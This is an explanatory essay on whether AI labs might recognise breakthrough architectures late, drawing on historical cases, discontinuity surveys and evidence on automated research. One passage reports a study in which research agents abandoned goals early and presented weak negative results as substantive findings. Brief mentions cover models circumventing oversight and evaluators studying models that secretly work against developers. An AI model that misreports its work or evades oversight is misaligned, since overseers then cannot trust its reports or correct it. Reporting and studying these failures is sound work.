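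Safety rules could force a laboratory to run smaller-scale tests it would rather skip. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, because it wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended. The decision concerned a stage of training rather than a new architecture, but it is an example of a laboratory using a ladder to test safety as well as performance.

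OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

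The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A better architecture would normally show its advantage earlier, in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Under the guidelines, a laboratory could finish a full-size pretraining run with a new design before it had to write any safety documentation, though it would still need the documentation before the next stage of training.

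OpenAI's later rules, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), require a safety review before a trained model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. But the reviews control who can use a finished model and don't require OpenAI to train models of intermediate ability, so they could postpone a public jump without making it smaller.

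Safety pauses have also been short compared with the nine months of progress that a tenfold gain represents. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report, says a September halt to training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models lasted 11 days. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. At a g of 20, six weeks of progress is a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute.

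A rule tied to capability would suit new architectures better than one tied to compute, because a design with a thousandfold gain could surpass today's best model in a fairly small run. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) describes a proposal of this kind from OpenAI's leaders. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, and complains that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

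### What outsiders would see

The developer can calculate m from its own tests and see parity approaching. But even if the jump happens over several runs inside the laboratory, everyone else could still see it all at once in a single release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of this difference. Employees using a model trained for long-running tasks observed failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. The public learned of the problem from the company's account of its response.

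Legal reporting would not necessarily disclose a breakthrough made inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU AI Act's definition of models with systemic risk, applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A small model that matched existing models and did nothing alarming might never fall within the framework's scope, even if its training results implied that a much more capable model was possible.

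If a laboratory did release a parity model, outsiders might mistake it for a product of distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output and can also match the best existing system at a low price. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation lets developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but doesn't by itself let them go beyond the larger model. A new architecture with the same apparent efficiency might do so as soon as its developer trained it at full size. The two kinds of release would look alike to customers, who couldn't tell from them whether a much more capable model might come next.

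In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, see more of its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can get access to unfinished models, source code and training data when an evaluation requires it. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. It is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, so it may never compare architectures. OpenAI can also ask it to remove confidential information, which would almost certainly include the details of a breakthrough design.

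OpenAI has also begun to publish how the perplexity of its models (a measure of how badly they predict text) has changed over time. A new architecture with a large gain in pretraining should appear as a sudden drop in perplexity. InfoCom reports that the numbers come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. They would give advance warning only if OpenAI published results for its test models before training the full-size one.

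## What past breakthroughs show about delay and abruptness

Several designs now common in large models were little used for years. The reassuring view depends on why each delay happened as much as on how long it lasted. It requires that researchers held back because the evidence from small models was unconvincing. If the cause was instead slow computers, scarce data, difficult engineering or lack of interest, the delay could end abruptly once that obstacle disappeared.

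The table covers six advances. Reasoning training and Muon are not architectures, but laboratories faced a similar decision about whether to trust them. The dates of general adoption are approximate because several leading laboratories don't publish their designs.

| Advance | First publication | Where the gain was first clear | First large-scale use | General adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | 1989, trained with backpropagation | 2012, on 1.3 million images | 2012 | 2013–14, in image recognition |
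| Attention and the Transformer | 2014 (attention), June 2017 (Transformer) | 2017, in translation models trained on eight chips | 2018–20 | About 2019, in language processing |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 (idea), January 2017 (modern form) | 2017, in models of up to 137 billion parameters | 2020–21 | 2024–25 |
| Linear-attention and state-space models | 2020 (linear attention), December 2023 (Mamba) | 2023, at up to 2.8 billion parameters | 2024–25, mixed with attention | Partial in 2026, mostly as hybrids |
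| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | September 2024 (o1), with earlier precursors | 2024, in a frontier model | 2024 | 2025 |
| Muon optimizer | Late 2024 | 2024, at 124 million parameters | July 2025, at a trillion parameters | Partial |

### Convolutional networks and the hardware lottery

A convolutional network scans every part of an image for the same small patterns. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation, the algorithm still used to train neural networks, and such networks soon read handwritten digits well. But according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), other methods often beat neural networks from the early 1990s until 2012. Researchers mostly designed image features by hand. They considered 60,000 tiny pictures of characters a highly challenging dataset, and nobody had established whether convolutional networks would work on large collections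 of realistic photographs.

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, finally provided a suitable test. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer was wrong if the right label was not among the program's five guesses. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a deep convolutional network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, reached 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The vast majority of the next year's entries used deep convolutional networks.

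That was 23 years after the 1989 network. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes much of the delay to unsuitable computers. Her term "hardware lottery" describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well, but they fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which quickly uses up that channel's capacity. Graphics processors, built for video games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once. Deeper networks became practical when researchers adapted these processors to neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

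Software held the field back too. The languages that AI researchers favored until the mid-1990s, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. The field also lacked some ideas. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) notes that many researchers consider the ReLU, a simpler function between layers, essential to the revival of neural networks. Researchers were already running convolutional networks on graphics processors in 2006, so hardware doesn't explain the whole delay. But once the contest provided enough data, the decisive result took only two years.

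Small tests could also have misled researchers into dropping the better approach. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested a network much like AlexNet on Caltech-101, an older collection of images in 101 categories. When they trained the network from scratch on 30 images per category, it labeled 46.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 84.3% for a leading rival method. When they first trained it on ImageNet and then retrained only its last layer on the same small collection, it reached 86.5%.

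This is the best example in the record of small-scale evidence hiding a large gain, but it gives the reassuring view little support. The small test produced a clear defeat, as it would for a missed breakthrough, rather than a promising win that cautious researchers declined to trust. Dotan and Milli add that the choice of test depends partly on which method is already popular. Small datasets suited the older methods, and after 2012 the field increasingly judged methods with plenty of data and compute, where deep networks do best. A laboratory whose screening tests were developed for Transformers could have a similar bias without noticing it.

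In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured how abrupt AlexNet's improvement was by comparing it with the trend of the previous two years. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points the next year with AlexNet. That was about four years' progress in one, which put AlexNet three years ahead of a straight-line trend in the error rate. The lead is four years if the straight line is fitted to the logarithm of the error, and six if it is fitted to the reciprocal. All three estimates depend on a trend drawn through just two points.

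The later results suggest a change of pace more than a single leap. The best error rate fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 (to 11.7%) and 43% in 2014 (to 6.7%), so the largest proportional fall came two years after the breakthrough. According to figures from OpenAI that Dotan and Milli reproduce, the compute used for landmark AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Researchers had found that a neglected design could make use of existing hardware, and they spent the following years exploiting this.

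Hooker thinks another hardware lottery is likely, because newer chips specialize in the operations today's networks use. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks for images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips. A new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, where hardware optimized for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

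Hooker admits that it's hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may simply be worse. But if one of these neglected ideas is good, small-scale noise is not holding it back, and better statistics would not help.

### A Transformer in several steps

The Transformer spread much faster. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to translation models built on recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. Other researchers soon let the tokens of a single text attend to each other. Residual connections, which create the residual stream, came from image recognition in 2015. In June 2017, Google researchers combined these parts, removed the recurrence, and let each layer run several attention operations in parallel.

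The Transformer's first results were convincing at modest scale. The larger of the two original models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the previous best English–German translation systems by more than two points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. OpenAI's first GPT followed a year later and Google's BERT a few months after that. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, appeared in May 2020. Doubts about the small-scale evidence can't have lasted long, since two leading laboratories built their main language models on the design within sixteen months. The remaining two years before GPT-3 depended more on whether anyone wanted to spend so much on a language model.

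People who expect gradual progress use this history to argue that the Transformer was not a sudden leap. Each of its components worked before they were combined. The best measured perplexity over time shows no obvious break when the Transformer arrived, only a possible change in slope of less than a factor of two. Researchers at Baidu also published scaling laws for LSTM language models in December 2017, before the Transformer was widely used.

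The opposing argument is that removing recurrence was a single large step, whatever came before it. Nobody got from an LSTM to a Transformer through a series of small adjustments that each improved the model slightly. Both sides can be right, because one is describing the design and the other its performance, and the best design can change completely in a year when performance stays close to its trend.

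Early adoption probably explains some of the smoothness. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and the measured exponents imply that the advantage at the original model's scale was only about a tenth of that at a typical 2023 budget. Laboratories adopted the design while their training runs were small, then gained the rest of the advantage gradually as the runs grew. If nobody had tried a Transformer until 2023, most of the gain would have arrived in one step. Smooth progress after early adoption is therefore weak evidence that late adoption would be smooth.

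### Mixture of experts and the cost of engineering

In a mixture of experts, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed the idea in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published its modern form in January 2017, in models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google then combined it with the Transformer, in models that reached 600 billion parameters in 2020 and 1.6 trillion in 2021.

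Despite these results, GPT-3 and many of the best-known large models of the next few years used all their parameters for every token. Mistral released a popular open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, DeepSeek's V3 followed a year later, and by 2025 most new large open models used the design. MiniMax's M2 uses 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters for each token, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

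Small-scale tests can't be the main reason for a delay of seven or eight years, since the 2017 evidence came from some of the largest networks of its time. The obstacles were mostly practical. If the router favors a few experts, the others learn little. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, and every parameter takes up memory even when idle. Early versions were also prone to unstable training. A laboratory that understood the benefit could still decide that its engineers' time was better spent on a simpler model.

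Public dates may also overstate the delay. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and never published its architecture, but many people in the industry believe it is a mixture of experts. The best available performance did not jump suddenly as the design spread. Laboratories adopted it at different times, improved it gradually, and used much of the benefit to lower costs.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

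Linear attention is the clearest case in which disappointing evidence slowed a design. Ordinary, or full, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention and state-space models keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead, so computation grows only in proportion to its length. They have the same drawback that limited LSTMs.

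Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues published a well-known form of linear attention in 2020. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model that matched Transformers about twice its size in tests at up to 2.8 billion parameters. Within four months, AI21 Labs had released Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Alibaba, Nvidia and others later released their own hybrids. In 2026, developers mostly use linear-attention and state-space layers to complement standard attention rather than replace it.

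The Chinese company MiniMax was one of the companies most committed to linear attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, used linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. But M2, released that October, went back to full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*.

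While MiniMax was developing Text-01, its small hybrid models did as well as full-attention models on popular benchmarks. At larger scale, the hybrids were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax then developed a proxy measure of this weakness that it could use on smaller models, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. The team still didn't know whether the measure would predict performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses it hadn't looked for.

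Further testing would have required a lot of compute. Sun writes that experiments on harder tasks need more compute to produce statistically significant results, which is a problem for a design whose purpose is to save compute. The training data also changed constantly, so an experiment run on last month's mixture might have the opposite result on the current one. Numerical problems with linear attention had already disrupted the reinforcement learning of an earlier model, M1.

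Other reasons had nothing to do with small tests. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens, but many versions spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, leaving a chip's arithmetic units idle. These versions also need more numerical precision, and MiniMax still had to make them work with two standard ways of serving models quickly: reusing earlier computation when conversations share the same opening, and having the model check several guessed tokens at once. Sun thought all these problems were solvable.

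MiniMax also tried to convert an existing model so that many of its layers attended only to nearby text. Performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. The team concluded that the model had formed many of its long-range attention patterns early in pretraining, and that later training could hardly change them. A design that would work if used from the start of training can therefore give a poor result when a laboratory introduces it too late.

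This episode is the best support in the record for the reassuring view. MiniMax saw small-scale results fail at large scale, stopped trusting them, and gave up a promising design for a while. But it had first responded to the good small-scale results by scaling the design up, and it stopped trusting them only after it had put the design into a very large model and built M1 on it.

The pause was also short. In May 2026, MiniMax previewed sparse attention for its next model, M3 (VentureBeat, *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*). In sparse attention, the model keeps the whole text available but looks at only a selected part of it for each token. This avoids the fixed-size summary, so M3 is not a simple return to the earlier design. According to the company's figures in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), reading the prompt is 9.7 times faster and generating a reply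 is 15.6 times faster for texts of a million tokens. These figures don't measure how well the model reasons.

MiniMax's bad experience quickly made other people doubtful too. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a developer whose team was building hybrids, says that within days people online had decided efficient attention was dead, and that he worried at first that he was wasting compute. He concluded that MiniMax had made a much narrower claim. If several laboratories drop a design because of one negative report, their doubts are not independent, and everyone is more likely to miss the same breakthrough. That didn't happen here, since other companies kept releasing hybrids.

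### Two advances that spread within months

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. This is the sharpest jump in performance among the six cases, though it was concentrated in mathematics, coding and science.

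OpenAI did not publish the method, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described how it was trained. One version, trained without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same competition during reinforcement learning. Most leading laboratories had their own reasoning models by the end of that year.

The idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning was at least two years old by then. Earlier models were probably too weak to benefit much, so this delay came from the threshold effect already described rather than from doubts about a promising small-scale result. DeepSeek found that even a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47% after similar reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained on R1's output reached 72.6%. A laboratory that ran only the first experiment would have considerably underestimated the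 method.

R1 arrived four months after o1, and convolutional networks came to dominate the ImageNet contest within a year. In both cases, one large-scale demonstration convinced other laboratories without each having to repeat the early tests. Distrust of small-scale results may delay the first laboratory, but it does little to slow the others once that laboratory has shown its results.

A laboratory trusted Muon's small-scale results almost immediately. Muon became known through a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Over time, entrants made training 15 times faster with 21 innovations, and Muon was among the most important. Moonshot AI tested a modified version on a 16-billion-parameter model in February 2025, and that July it used Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Muon went from the contest to K2 in about nine months.

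Moonshot modified Muon to scale it up. It adjusted the size of the updates to suit different parts of the network, and for K2 it added a way to stop attention scores from growing too large. The contest may also have made the original result unusually believable, because each entrant had to beat a record that many people had already tried to improve, which removes much of the unfair tuning found in ordinary papers. Muon brought no visible jump in capability, but its quick adoption shows that a laboratory will sometimes take a modest small-scale gain seriously without waiting years for proof.

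### How often technologies jump

Six cases are too few to give a base rate. The largest relevant survey is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, collected historical data on 38 measures of progress, and extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential. It then calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new point was. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units (100 years of progress at the old rate) in five years, the new point would be 95 years ahead.

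They called a lead of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and a lead of more than 100 years a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the break convincing.

| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one discontinuity of over 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with at least one large discontinuity | 15 |
| Trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity | 12 |
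| Separate events behind all the discontinuities | 63 |
| Events that caused a large, robust discontinuity | 10 |

Large, robust discontinuities appeared in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts chose the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. In a separate review, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the figure from 24% to 8%.

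An accompanying post, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), gives two other rates. Each trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, but these accounted for about 14% of all the progress. The first rate is low mainly because some of the trends include thousands of years of slow progress. The second is the better guide for AI because AI progresses so quickly, though it also comes from trends that AI Impacts selected for their jumps.

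The two AI measures in the survey, ImageNet error and the strength of chess programs, had no discontinuity of ten years or more. This offers limited reassurance because a major breakthrough can fall below that threshold. If effective compute grows 20-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a new architecture would have to multiply it by about ten trillion to put AI ten years ahead of its trend. Even Greenblatt's 400-fold jump would be too small. AlexNet also fell short of the threshold, though it changed the direction of the field.

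The survey is more useful for suggesting how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Before 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft were improving in speed and range, but their speed made no difference to the record for the fastest crossing until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight, they were about four times faster than the fastest liners, so the steady progress in aircraft appeared in the record all at once.

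A new architecture could behave similarly if it improved for years at a task it couldn't yet do well enough to be useful. Grace notes that anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles would bring. Someone tracking a new architecture's scaling curve might likewise see a jump coming while ordinary comparisons with the Transformer still showed no sign of it.

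Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump, including a new physical phenomenon, enormous investment and the need for a critical mass. She also suggests that scientists understood the possibility only after it was worth pursuing on a huge scale. Laboratories would be in a very similar position if they discovered a breakthrough architecture when they already owned the machines to exploit it.

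Progress also tends to speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but the ImageNet results after 2012 fit it well.

### The breakthroughs that history leaves out

A history of breakthroughs includes only those that somebody eventually recognized. If a design from 2015 would transform large models but nobody has tried it in one, it appears in the record as an ordinary failure, or doesn't appear at all. The record therefore makes delays look shorter than they are.

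The error could be large. Suppose researchers publish one breakthrough a year for 20 years, and laboratories recognize half of them after one year and the other half after 30. After those 20 years, a historian would find about ten recognized breakthroughs, all with a delay of one year, and might reasonably conclude that laboratories recognize good ideas quickly, even though the average delay across all 20 would be 15.5 years.

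The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer cases. Convolutional networks took 23 years to spread, and the modern form of mixture of experts came 26 years after the original idea, while most of the recent advances spread within a few years. Laboratories may have become faster, since far more people now work on AI with far more compute. But a design first published in 2017 could not yet have a delay of 23 years.

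The record also omits most cases where doubt was justified. A laboratory that tests a promising design, distrusts the result and drops it has no reason to publish. MiniMax's explanation is valuable partly because such accounts are rare. With so few, nobody can tell how often cautious laboratories have avoided a false alarm and how often they have missed a real breakthrough.

Laboratories could partly measure how many breakthroughs small-scale screening misses by training a random sample of the rejected designs at much larger scale. If none of 50 sampled designs succeeded, the share of breakthroughs among the rejects would probably be below about 6%. With thousands of rejected designs, that could still be many missed breakthroughs, and the experiment would not test ideas that suit only hardware nobody has built.

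## Whether automated research would shorten the delay

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the everyday work of AI research. If they could also do most of the work of a scaling ladder, a laboratory might recognize a breakthrough architecture within weeks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jeff Dean hoped that researchers steering an automated search could sift ideas 100 times faster than researchers who look after each experiment by hand. Noam Shazeer said in the same interview that experiments at the largest scale would not speed up, and that researchers would still have to work out why a single run had gone well or badly. Dean proposed more and better hardware as a solution.

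### Which parts of the delay agents can remove

Agents can propose designs, write code, look for good settings and start small tests at any hour. But they can't make a run finish much sooner on the same chips unless they find more efficient code for it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. The next table uses invented numbers for a single design and assumes that agents make the first two stages ten times faster.

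| Stage | Weeks now | Weeks with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 12 | 1.2 |
| Tuning and small tests | 8 | 0.8 |
| Test at a tenth of frontier compute | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier run | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 36 | 18 |

The total only halves. But recognition comes before the frontier run, and the time to recognition falls from 23 weeks to five.

The table leaves out hesitation, which may last longer than all the tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic once its model, Claude, was writing most of the code. In a scaling ladder, the constraint could similarly become the large tests or the people who decide whether to pay for them.

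Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some long training runs by repeatedly improving a model that is already trained. This helps little with a new architecture, which usually has to be pretrained from scratch.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposed that today's researchers have a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, and asked what would happen if there were a thousand times as many researchers. Multiplication gives 100 breakthroughs a year. Shazeer answered "maybe". To use all 100, a laboratory that completed four frontier runs a year would have to put 25 into each, and Shazeer estimated that about half of improvements combine badly.

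### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio compares time worked, not results.

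The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Agents probably caused some of that increase, but OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over the same period. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and scale up. Agents therefore contribute least when a laboratory decides whether to accept or reject a design.

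OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. An episode in August suggests that its researchers already had more experiments to run than its chips could handle. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

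Anthropic published a different measure in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated its research and development on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March figure at 1%. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work reached AL5.

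The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't measure how much faster research became or how often Claude chose which architecture to test. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

### Agents that gave up too early

The most useful independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each of the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for chips, and it did all of the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission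 and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but rejected their own hypotheses after trying them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They also presented negative results as substantive findings when their tests were too weak to support them. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. If agents screened architectures this way, a laboratory could miss breakthroughs at a much higher rate while appearing to test everything.

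Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. A laboratory could also leave less to the agents' judgment, for example by requiring tests with several seeds and two model sizes before an agent may drop a design.

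Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. This ability would help a laboratory choose which designs to test in a larger model. However, a system that learned from published results might undervalue an architecture very different from the ones in those results.

### What transferred from a small automated search

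In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported on autoresearch, a tool that lets an agent improve a small language model's training code. According to AI Productivity, the agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, evaluates the result and tries again. It can run about 12 experiments an hour on one chip.

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days on a 12-layer version of Karpathy's nanochat model. About 20 of them (3%) lowered the loss on held-out text, which is close to Shazeer's 2%. The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

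This is a real case of transfer, but the gains were very small. Together, the 20 changes multiplied efficiency by 1.12, an average gain of about 0.6% each, so the combined result can't establish that every change helped. A 24-layer nanochat is also tiny compared with a frontier model.

Most of the changes were probably adjustments to settings rather than new designs. In another run, described in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, the agent kept 15 improvements from 83 experiments. These included a smaller batch, different learning rates, a longer slowdown at the end of training and a few changes to how far back attention reaches. Five-minute runs can't establish whether the discarded changes would help larger models, although Garry's List claims the agent was right to discard them.

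Autoresearch is therefore better evidence that agents can tune a model than that they can invent an architecture. Automated tuning would still reduce both false alarms and missed breakthroughs, because it gives the old and new designs an equal chance. At 12 runs an hour, one chip could try 256 combinations of settings in about 21 hours. Lourie and colleagues needed that many combinations at each model size. Tuning 10,000 designs this way would take about 213,000 chip-hours, or roughly two hours on 100,000 chips. The compute required rises steeply with larger models.

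### Whether a shortage of compute would hold agents back

People on online forums have argued for years about whether a huge supply of automated researchers could speed up AI progress without more chips. One side thinks better researchers can choose ideas more carefully and learn more from small experiments. The other thinks ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute, however good the researchers are.

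Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They described research effort with a standard formula from economics:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labor (by people or AI), and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort no matter how much labor is added.

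Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories changed their ratio of compute to staff as the relative price of the two changed. When K was the raw amount of research compute, σ was 2.58, which means labor could replace compute quite easily. When they instead defined K as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

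Suppose labor grows 100-fold, the other input stays fixed, and γ is 0.5. Research effort then grows about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but only about 8% if σ is 0.1.

The two estimates differ because the price of each operation fell sharply relative to wages, while frontier runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. As operations became cheaper, laboratories bought far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace people. In Whitfill and Wu's data, laboratories also kept running near-frontier experiments despite the rising price, which would make sense if people could not replace those experiments.

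Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

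Their second model also includes a factor x for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of frontier compute is accurate, x is 1,000, because a laboratory can run 1,000 useful experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. A fixed x doesn't change the estimate of σ. But if agents learned to extrapolate better, x would grow and a laboratory would get more useful experiments from the same chips. So the dispute about compute depends heavily on whether small-scale tests can become reliable.

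Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict what works at the frontier. Such experiments may reveal little as frontier models grow, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could plausibly improve these predictions. Whitfill and Wu give some reason for optimism. Better software makes research runs and training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. If progress came from software alone, small tests would therefore not fall further behind the frontier. The gap widens when companies build larger clusters and use them for larger frontier runs.

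Sholto Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini program about five times faster, which falls between the two estimates. His guess implies that the pace of progress grows as compute to the power 0.7. If ten times the compute and ten times the labor together would make progress ten times faster, labor has an exponent of 0.3, and ten times the labor alone would only double the pace.

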